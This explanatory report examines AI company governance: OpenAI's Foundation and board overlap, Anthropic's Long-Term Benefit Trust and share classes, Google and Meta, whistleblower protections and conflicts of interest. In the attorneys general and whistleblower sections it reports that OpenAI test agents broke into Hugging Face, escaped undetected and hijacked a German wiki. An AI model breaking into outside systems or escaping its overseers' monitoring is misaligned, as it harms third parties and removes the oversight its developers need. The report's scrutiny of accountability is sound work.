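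The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's control of the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the restructuring published a year after the deal, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for putting profit ahead of safety, nine of the 11 votes would belong to the people facing removal. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the one-year deadline. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent.

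Overlap between the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board has a practical justification, because a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would depend on executives to tell it what was going on. But directors can also stay informed by attending the company's board as observers without a vote, as Christiano already does, and more of them could do so.

Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. But she doubted that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the money, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

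### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The affected people cannot enforce this duty, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to strike the balance. Before Anthropic's listing, suing required 2% of its shares. Now $2 million worth is enough, which is a tiny fraction of the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable to the public.

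Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries the right to elect and remove most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

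The seven founders control that general vote. Their jointly owned company holds the only Class F share, which gives them 50.1% of the votes. The share carries no right to profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which is roughly a tenth of the company for all seven. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would still keep their voting majority.

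Members of the public buy Class A shares, which split the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters at all. (OpenAI and Anthropic both have a Class N. At OpenAI it carries control of the company, and at Anthropic it carries next to none.)

The founders' majority has limits. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, and the founders may choose to give it up ten years after the listing. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters story cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow an outside shareholder's attempt to take over a board.

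Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. In November 2026, four of the five seats were filled. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

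None of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust became known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can notice that a chief executive is misleading them without being specialists, but judging a dispute about whether a model can design a pathogen takes technical expertise, for which they depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers.

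Founders also helped pick the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### How the trust can lose

The trust can fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but only three without anyone else's consent, which is one short of a majority. The fourth seat belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, when the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

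Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic used this exemption to appoint her, according to KSL. She therefore helps decide whether the trust's choice of director goes to a staff vote, even though she is one of the leaders the trust is supposed to check.

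Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. The two groups are quite likely to act together in a crisis. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive almost unanimously in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own shares, so holding back a lucrative model would cost them money.

The staff vote isn't unreasonable, because trustees who appoint their own successors could also go wrong, and employees know more about the models than almost anyone else. But nothing in the reported terms lets employees call a vote against the founders.

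Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the trust had not replaced him by early October. The board still had a vacancy when the company filed its prospectus. That left three directors the trust had chosen (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three it had not (Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital). Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, so it is at least partly to blame.

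Shareholders can also abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older critique, focused on this danger because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Ending the trust takes 85% of the ordinary shareholders, according to 凤凰网, unless the trust decides to dissolve itself and the board approves. The founders and employees can much more easily keep the trust from gaining a majority on the board.

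### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. Its parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation (Lévesque, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, 2026). DeepMind's leaders answer to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to a board that shareholders elect. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a narrow majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but that Google ended the talks in 2021.

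Alphabet's directors could still hold back a dangerous model, because American courts give directors a lot of discretion in business decisions and a catastrophe would be terrible for shareholders. But they would have to justify the decision as good for shareholders in the long run, whereas OpenAI's directors would have to disregard shareholders altogether.

Meta gives its founder the most power of the four companies. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then replace the board. Anthropic's founders have a voting majority too, but they can't use it to remove the trust's directors.

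| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet (Google) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation, almost entirely | The trust chooses four, with conditions on one; the founders' votes decide three | Shareholders, with two founders holding a narrow majority | Zuckerberg's votes decide |
| What directors must weigh when safety and profit conflict | The mission only | Shareholders, affected people and the public purpose | Shareholders' interests | Shareholders' interests |
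| Who can halt a release against the chief executive's wishes | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board | The board | The board | The board, until Zuckerberg replaces it |
| Public officials with special terms over governance | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None | None | None |

### A director who thinks a model is too dangerous

Suppose a company plans to launch a finished model in two weeks. One director and the chief executive have both seen test results suggesting that the model would help amateurs make a biological weapon, but the chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough.

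At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it's safe to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the launch even if the model meets every threshold in OpenAI's framework. Directors on the committee therefore have more influence over a launch than other directors, who have to persuade the committee to act or win over a majority of the company's board.

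If Altman ignored the committee, the board could dismiss him, and an attorney general could go to court over the broken terms. The board would probably hesitate, given what happened in 2023. But this time it could tell staff that the safety committee ordered a halt and he refused, which is much easier to accept than a vague complaint about candour.

If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopped a model's release, the public might never find out, because California's SB 53 wouldn't require a transparency report on that model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality. If OpenAI launched a model over a director's objections, its published risk summary wouldn't need to mention them.

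Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on such releases. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy left these decisions to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.

A worried director could start with the board's safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust. The full board is a more certain route, since Delaware law gives it authority over the whole business. With all seven seats filled, the director needs three colleagues to agree.

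If the board refuses, the director could go to the trustees, but they can't order a halt. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors. They could replace three without opposition, but a fourth might require a staff vote, and all that would be hard to finish in two weeks.

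The trustees may also be slow to find out. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required advance notice to the trust of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops interpreted this requirement as a chance for the trust to intervene through its directors. Launching a model on Anthropic's own servers might not count as a transfer, so the trustees could depend on the director to tell them about it.

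Outsiders do have one advantage at Anthropic. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows about the disagreement, SEC rules require the company to file a report describing it within four business days. The company must also publish any letter the director wrote about it. A director who had lost an argument over safety could therefore put the objection on the public record by resigning, without leaking anything. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI while it remains private.

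The rule didn't apply to Anthropic either when Kreps left in May. He announced his departure on LinkedIn, and outsiders could only presume that a conflict of interest was the reason. The rule is still limited, because it works only if the director gives up the seat, and a director who wants to avoid a row can cite personal reasons.

### What the prospectus revealed, and what it left out

Until October 2026, the public knew little about who controlled Anthropic. Neither the trust's governing agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, loops noted, and the trust had no duty to file anything. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque, with undisclosed terms and the power to block major decisions.

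Anthropic's prospectus supplied most of the facts needed to work out who would win a dispute inside the company. Anthropic published them when securities law required it to.

Anthropic's prospectus disclosed less about safety. Lichtenberg reports that it warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is partly because a prospectus is for investors, and a company trying to sell shares has good reason to sound normal.

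A prospectus shows investors who holds power over a company, including exactly how many votes the founders have. But the company generally doesn't have to disclose each time its directors delayed a model or its trustees objected to a plan, which would be better evidence of whether the governance structure works.

OpenAI has yet to go through this process, and most of what the public knows about its controls comes from the memorandum with California. In July, EyesOnOpenAI asked the SEC to make sure OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks before it sells shares. The timing may be bad, because according to Aguilar and Bracy, the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations.

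### What the attorneys general can do

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. The committee can also demand changes to safety procedures, which would include how OpenAI runs such tests, but it has to know that something is wrong. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the agents escaped undetected, and OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before.

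Delaware and California, the two states that had approved OpenAI's restructuring, both took action. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served the company with an investigative subpoena. California sued two weeks later. It is asking for, among other things, an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change its conduct. If a judge grants one, OpenAI's leaders will have to obey it whether or not their board agrees.

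This is stronger accountability than anything inside the company, but it is much slower. The suit came four months after the attack and could take years to resolve. Judging by the laws cited in its heading, it doesn't seem to depend on the 2025 memorandum, so California could bring a similar case against a developer that had never been a charity. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to the report card.

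The memorandum matters more for prevention. Bonta and Jennings can insist that the Foundation keep real control of OpenAI, and can object before the company weakens it. No public official has an equivalent role at Anthropic. As its designers described it in 2023, the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees stopped doing their job, the parties with the right to complain would be those the trust exists to restrain. That looks like the biggest flaw in Anthropic's design, and the company could fix it by giving an outside body the right to enforce the trust's purpose.

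### Whether profit wins anyway

Lévesque doubts that any of these differences matter much. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, she compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any tension in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI systems, which is so high that developers must keep going back to investors.

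Anthropic is under financial pressure to release its models, because an unreleased model doesn't help to pay its bills. According to Zinner, the company has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also hold non-voting shares, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

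The companies would reply that they built their structures to resist this pressure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon, and that a responsible company had to restrain itself if the law was not going to restrain developers in time. The founders' voting majority serves a similar purpose by preventing impatient shareholders from forcing a launch. OpenAI can point to a charity that appoints its directors and a rule that excludes profit from safety decisions.

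OpenAI's history mostly supports Lévesque. It went from a non-profit to a capped-profit company and then to a public benefit corporation, and it needed far more capital at each stage. But the last change is also the best evidence against her. Earlier proposals would have left the non-profit with little control over the business, while the final terms let it choose the directors and halt releases. Attorneys general got concessions that investors had no obvious reason to want, so financial interest doesn't always win, at least when someone with legal power opposes it.

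There is less evidence about Anthropic. The founders' majority protects them from shareholders, but it leaves the decision to seven people who own about a tenth of a very valuable company, and it doesn't reduce pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow down on its own, because other steps to pace development have to apply across the industry. The filing also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. A director who wanted to hold back a model would have to answer that argument even if shareholders put no pressure on the company to release it.

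Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve "any" tension in favour of money is stronger than the public evidence allows. The public sees the launches that go ahead but usually not the ones a committee quietly delays, so the public record may exaggerate how often profit wins. The companies could easily correct this without revealing anything dangerous about their models. OpenAI's safety committee could publish, once a year, the number of releases it had delayed or made conditional, and Anthropic's trust could report how often it had formally objected to a management decision.

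## Whistleblowers and agreements that silence staff

Some employees know when a safety committee has delayed a model, which the public rarely learns. Staff also know which tests a model failed and how closely anyone monitored it while it ran. Outsiders can find out some things themselves, as independent researchers did when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in 2026, but more often they depend on an insider to tell them.

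Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman in October, which cites the *New York Times*. Greg Casar, one of the Democrats, had already written to OpenAI over the summer, but its reply didn't mention the warnings, and he learned of them from the newspaper.

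### Whistleblowers, leakers and public resignations

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body that could act on it. A leaker passes on confidential information without permission, whether for conscience, money or gossip. An employee who resigns in public criticises the employer openly but needn't reveal anything confidential. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, a news digest by LampLighter (2026), reports that David Robinson did this in October 2026, saying that OpenAI wasn't showing "the level of care" that AI needs.

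Someone who gives a journalist documents about a dangerous model is both a whistleblower and a leaker. Under California law, protection depends mostly on who receives the information. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says the law protects reports to the government or within the company, but not reports to the press or private third parties. He thinks reports to outside AI safety groups probably shouldn't be protected.

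A dispute at OpenAI shows that the labels can be hard to apply. Around 1 October 2026, the company fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to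 police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026).

The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they shared nothing confidential and dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Either OpenAI fired them for doing ordinary work, or they gave confidential information to people whom whistleblower law doesn't recognise. The law would help them only if they could show that OpenAI fired them for a protected report, such as a warning to their managers. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company could let an independent lawyer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

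### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) if they wanted to keep their vested equity (the stake they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that his refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, and that the agreement would have bound him for life. OpenAI dropped the policy after press coverage.

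A non-disparagement agreement restricts people more than ordinary confidentiality does, because it covers opinions as well as information. A former employee could break one just by calling the company careless.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. They asked companies to:

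1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
2. set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns;
3. support a culture in which staff can criticise risks openly, including to regulators and the public;
4. not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

There was another row in July 2024, when insiders said that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to make staff ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports and published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

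Under the current version, which OpenAI (2026) published in January, staff can report to government bodies, including Congress, without telling the company first. They can also use an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI set up in April 2024, before either dispute. But the company never accepted the fourth request. It lists leaks to the media as misconduct in its policy and asks staff to report them.

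### Who SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in every industry who report a suspected breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53. SB 53 also protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they report dangers that break no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

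The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for that is as high as in the rest of SB 53, so a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count. LawAI points out that New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. But SB 53 only requires covered employees to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so they don't have to be right about it.

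Covered employees can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law also doesn't explicitly protect employees who go public, even when danger is imminent.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, the company must show reports and its responses to officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The board can therefore learn of problems that executives might prefer to hide. The channel's anonymity is limited, because only a few people may know about a particular test and SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify who made a report.

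An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof favours the employee, who has to show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Without this rule many cases would be hopeless, because outsiders can rarely tell why a company fired someone. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

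Courts can also issue temporary orders against retaliation and award legal fees. The state's fine is at most $10,000, so a large company risks much more from the lawsuit.

SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. Today, OpenAI couldn't use its old exit terms to keep covered employees from going to the attorney general, but the law doesn't ban non-disparagement agreements in general.

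Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Their findings suggest that programmes work better if they pay rewards, allow anonymous reports and advise people considering coming forward, though thirty cases can't show how much each feature matters. SB 53 offers no reward, and LawAI found no guarantee of anonymity for reports to the attorney general.

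### Federal and European law

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so it now covers Anthropic's employees. It would protect someone who reported the company for misleading investors about safety, but not someone who reported only that a model was dangerous.

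Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and companies couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. In August they were still urging Congress to act.

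The EU goes further. Its AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected the people who make them. The directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and board members as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press, but only if the authorities failed to act in time, the public faces imminent danger, or a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This press protection is close to the right-to-warn letter's fourth request. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but EU law would probably give them little protection if their employer found out and fired them.

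### Which companies publish their policies

OpenAI has published a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has published one that covers only suspected breaches of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that weren't public at the time, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports insiders. Google DeepMind had no public policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). xAI told the institute that it had a policy but kept it private.

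A published policy shows what a company promises, but not whether it keeps those promises. A comparison in AIWI's *AI Companies*, apparently from 2025, found that none of six developers published information about outcomes. AIWI also campaigned for companies to publish their policies. The Information reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

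### Three people with something to report

SB 53 doesn't protect a freelance contractor in California who tests models for a large developer and discovers that the company hid a critical safety incident from the state. California's general whistleblower statute doesn't either, because both laws cover only employees. Early drafts of SB 53 included contractors, but late amendments removed them, according to the California Assembly's analysis. LawAI thinks that someone working full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they count as an employee.

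OpenAI's policy covers contractors, and Anthropic's seems to cover outside evaluators, but either company can rewrite its policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that extending legal protection to contractors could require extra reporting channels. The extra burden seems small if OpenAI already lets contractors use its hotline. SB 53's worst gap is probably that it leaves out contractors, whom developers often hire for safety testing.

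Next, an engineer thinks the company is rushing its tests to meet a launch date, which is legal but dangerous. A covered employee who reasonably fears a catastrophe is protected when reporting this to the attorney general. An engineer on an ordinary product team is not protected for the same report, and neither employee is protected if the likely harm is below the threshold.

However, if the rushed tests break the company's published safety framework, they also break SB 53, and any employee can report them. A precise framework therefore gives staff more to report, which is another reason for a company to keep its promises vague.

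Finally, a researcher at a Californian safety non-profit believes that a funder made it suppress a report criticising a company in which the funder owns shares. SB 53 doesn't apply, because the non-profit doesn't train frontier models. The general statute protects its staff only when they report suspected illegality, and a funder can usually ask for changes to research without breaking any law. The researcher would be protected for reporting, say, a false tax return or the misuse of charitable money.

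American charities must state on their tax returns whether they have a written whistleblower policy, but federal tax law doesn't require them to have one. Safety groups that want AI companies to protect dissenters should have a policy of their own, and it should cover pressure from funders.

### The companies' objections

AI companies' main objection to whistleblower protections is that whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used this argument to lobby against laws with such protections, according to The Information, although Anthropic supported SB 53. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI researcher Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. This distinction answers much of the objection. For example,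 the fact that nobody monitored a test is confidential, but it wouldn't help a competitor build anything. The objection is also weak when applied to reports to officials, since California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law.

The security objection is stronger. Some of the information in OpenAI's investigation of the three researchers concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. Such details could help someone steal a model, so a company has good reason to stop staff from sharing them informally, even with well-meaning safety groups. But this is an argument for giving staff a secure official channel to experts. LawAI says California's agencies still need access to such expertise. If staff think nobody in government will understand a warning, they are more likely to go to a journalist.

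Whistleblowers can also be wrong. An employee may see one alarming test result without knowing about another team's safeguards, and according to OpenAI's policy, resolving safety concerns often takes a lot of context. A mistaken report to a regulator usually takes up some of the company's staff time, but a mistaken press story can do serious damage. The strict burden of proof also makes it riskier to dismiss a poor performer who has filed a report.

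Most whistleblowers probably give their employer a chance to tell them if they are mistaken. Three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the problem internally, according to *Call on AI Companies*. The recipients' information had proved useful, so whistleblowers who were mistaken may have behaved differently.

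## Conflicts of interest and what disclosing them achieves

A funder has a conflict of interest if it owns shares in an AI company and pays for research on that company, as in the example of the Californian non-profit. So does a researcher who reviews a model built by her husband's employer. Neither has necessarily done anything wrong, but arguments about conflicts of interest often become heated because people hear the term as an accusation.

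### Primary and secondary interests

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, who proposed it for medicine in 1993. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes a version that defines it as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, usually money. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate and cause trouble only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

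Suppose an engineer owns $500,000 of shares in a developer and joins a panel that will decide whether the government should buy the developer's model. She has a conflict of interest from her first day on the panel, even if she votes honestly. Voting to enrich herself would be a different and worse offence, according to Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*.

Thompson thinks conflict-of-interest rules exist so that nobody has to investigate motives. People with a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them, but on this view that misses the point. Outsiders can't see why someone made a decision, the person may not fully know either, and seriously investigating would be very intrusive. Judging the decision alone doesn't work well either, since most people affected by expert judgments can't assess them, and those who can may only be able to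 do so after the damage is done. Conflicts can also weaken public confidence, because even sound research may not persuade anyone if its author stood to profit from the result.

Thompson also dislikes rules against "even the appearance of a conflict of interest", because they imply that the conflict isn't real until somebody gives in to it.

An employee who owes her company confidentiality and the public a warning has what the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* calls a conflict of obligation, because either duty could plausibly come first. This differs from a conflict of interest, in which everyone agrees in advance which interest should come first.

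### Money, relationships, careers and beliefs

Financial interests include salaries, shares, consulting fees and grants. Relational interests come from spouses, relatives, close friends and former students. Career interests include promotion, recognition and the hope of a future job. Most rules concentrate on money. Thompson's reason is that money, though no more corrupting than ambition or friendship, is easier to measure and therefore easier to regulate fairly. In AI the amounts are also unusually large, since an early employee's shares in a frontier developer can be worth many times a researcher's salary.

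Career interests can encourage or discourage criticism. A graduate student who hopes to work at a frontier developer has a reason to soften criticism of it. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) that academics in his field have the opposite incentive, because journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that praises it.

People disagree about whether beliefs should be disclosed as conflicts of interest. The journal *Science* asks authors to disclose political, religious and other beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication, as the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out in a comment on O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026). Beliefs can distort judgment as much as money does, but a belief about the subject is often a result of someone's research rather than an interest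 that competes with it. A person who studies AI for ten years and concludes that it is dangerous hasn't acquired a secondary interest. If she had, anyone who knew enough about AI to reach a conclusion would have a conflict of interest. Readers can also usually tell from the text what an author believes, but they can't tell what shares the author owns.

Another reason to treat companies differently, according to O'Connor, is that an industry often gets involved in academia to protect a dangerous product. Lin replied that religious and political organisations sometimes do much the same thing.

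Authors can resolve most of this dispute by disclosing the money and jobs that depend on a belief, rather than the belief itself. A safety researcher has a financial interest in AI being dangerous if her funder would stop paying her on learning that she had changed her mind. An analyst at a think tank that companies finance to oppose regulation has the opposite interest for the same reason. Both can disclose the conflict by naming the funder, without having to state their own beliefs about AI.

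### From disclosure to prohibition

There are four main remedies for a conflict of interest. Here they are from mildest to strictest:

1. Disclosure: the person tells others about the interest and carries on.
2. Recusal: the person keeps the interest but steps out of the decision.
3. Divestment: the person gets rid of the interest, for example by selling shares, and stays in the decision.
4. Prohibition: a rule bars anyone with the interest from the role.

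The order isn't perfect, because recusing yourself from every important decision can be a greater burden than selling a few shares. In Thompson's view, the strictness of the remedy should match the severity of the conflict, which depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely if the sum is large relative to the person's income, if the relationship is long and close, or if the person has a lot of discretion. A lab technician has less discretion than the scientist who designs the trial, so the technician's shares matter less. The potential harm grows with the number of people affected and shrinks if somebody independent reviews the decision. AI policy writing does badly on these criteria, because authors choose their own questions and evidence, and many reports never go through outside review.

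The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a good example of recusal. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies the index scores. According to a note on the first page, Wan and colleagues had finalised all the scores by then, Klyman took no further part, and a co-author independently reviewed his contributions. The note would be even better if it said when he began discussing the job.

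Divestment is often difficult in AI. Employees of a private developer may be able to sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Officials sometimes use a blind trust, in which a trustee manages their investments without telling them what the trust holds, but this achieves little at first because they remember what they put in.

Anthropic bars members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust from having a financial stake in the company. A ban like this excludes expertise, since many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Thompson suggests partial bans. The owner of a drug patent might be barred from leading the drug's trial but could still advise on the dose. Similarly, a developer's engineer could explain a model to a government panel without having a vote on the panel.

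Disclosure is the cheapest and by far the most popular remedy for conflicts of interest, and the stricter remedies all depend on it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. The consumer group Public Citizen warned a committee working on conflicts of interest in medicine that disclosure alone can amount to "an evasion of responsibility", because it leaves the reader to work out how a $50,000 stake in a drug company affects an author's judgment.

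### The coin-jar experiment

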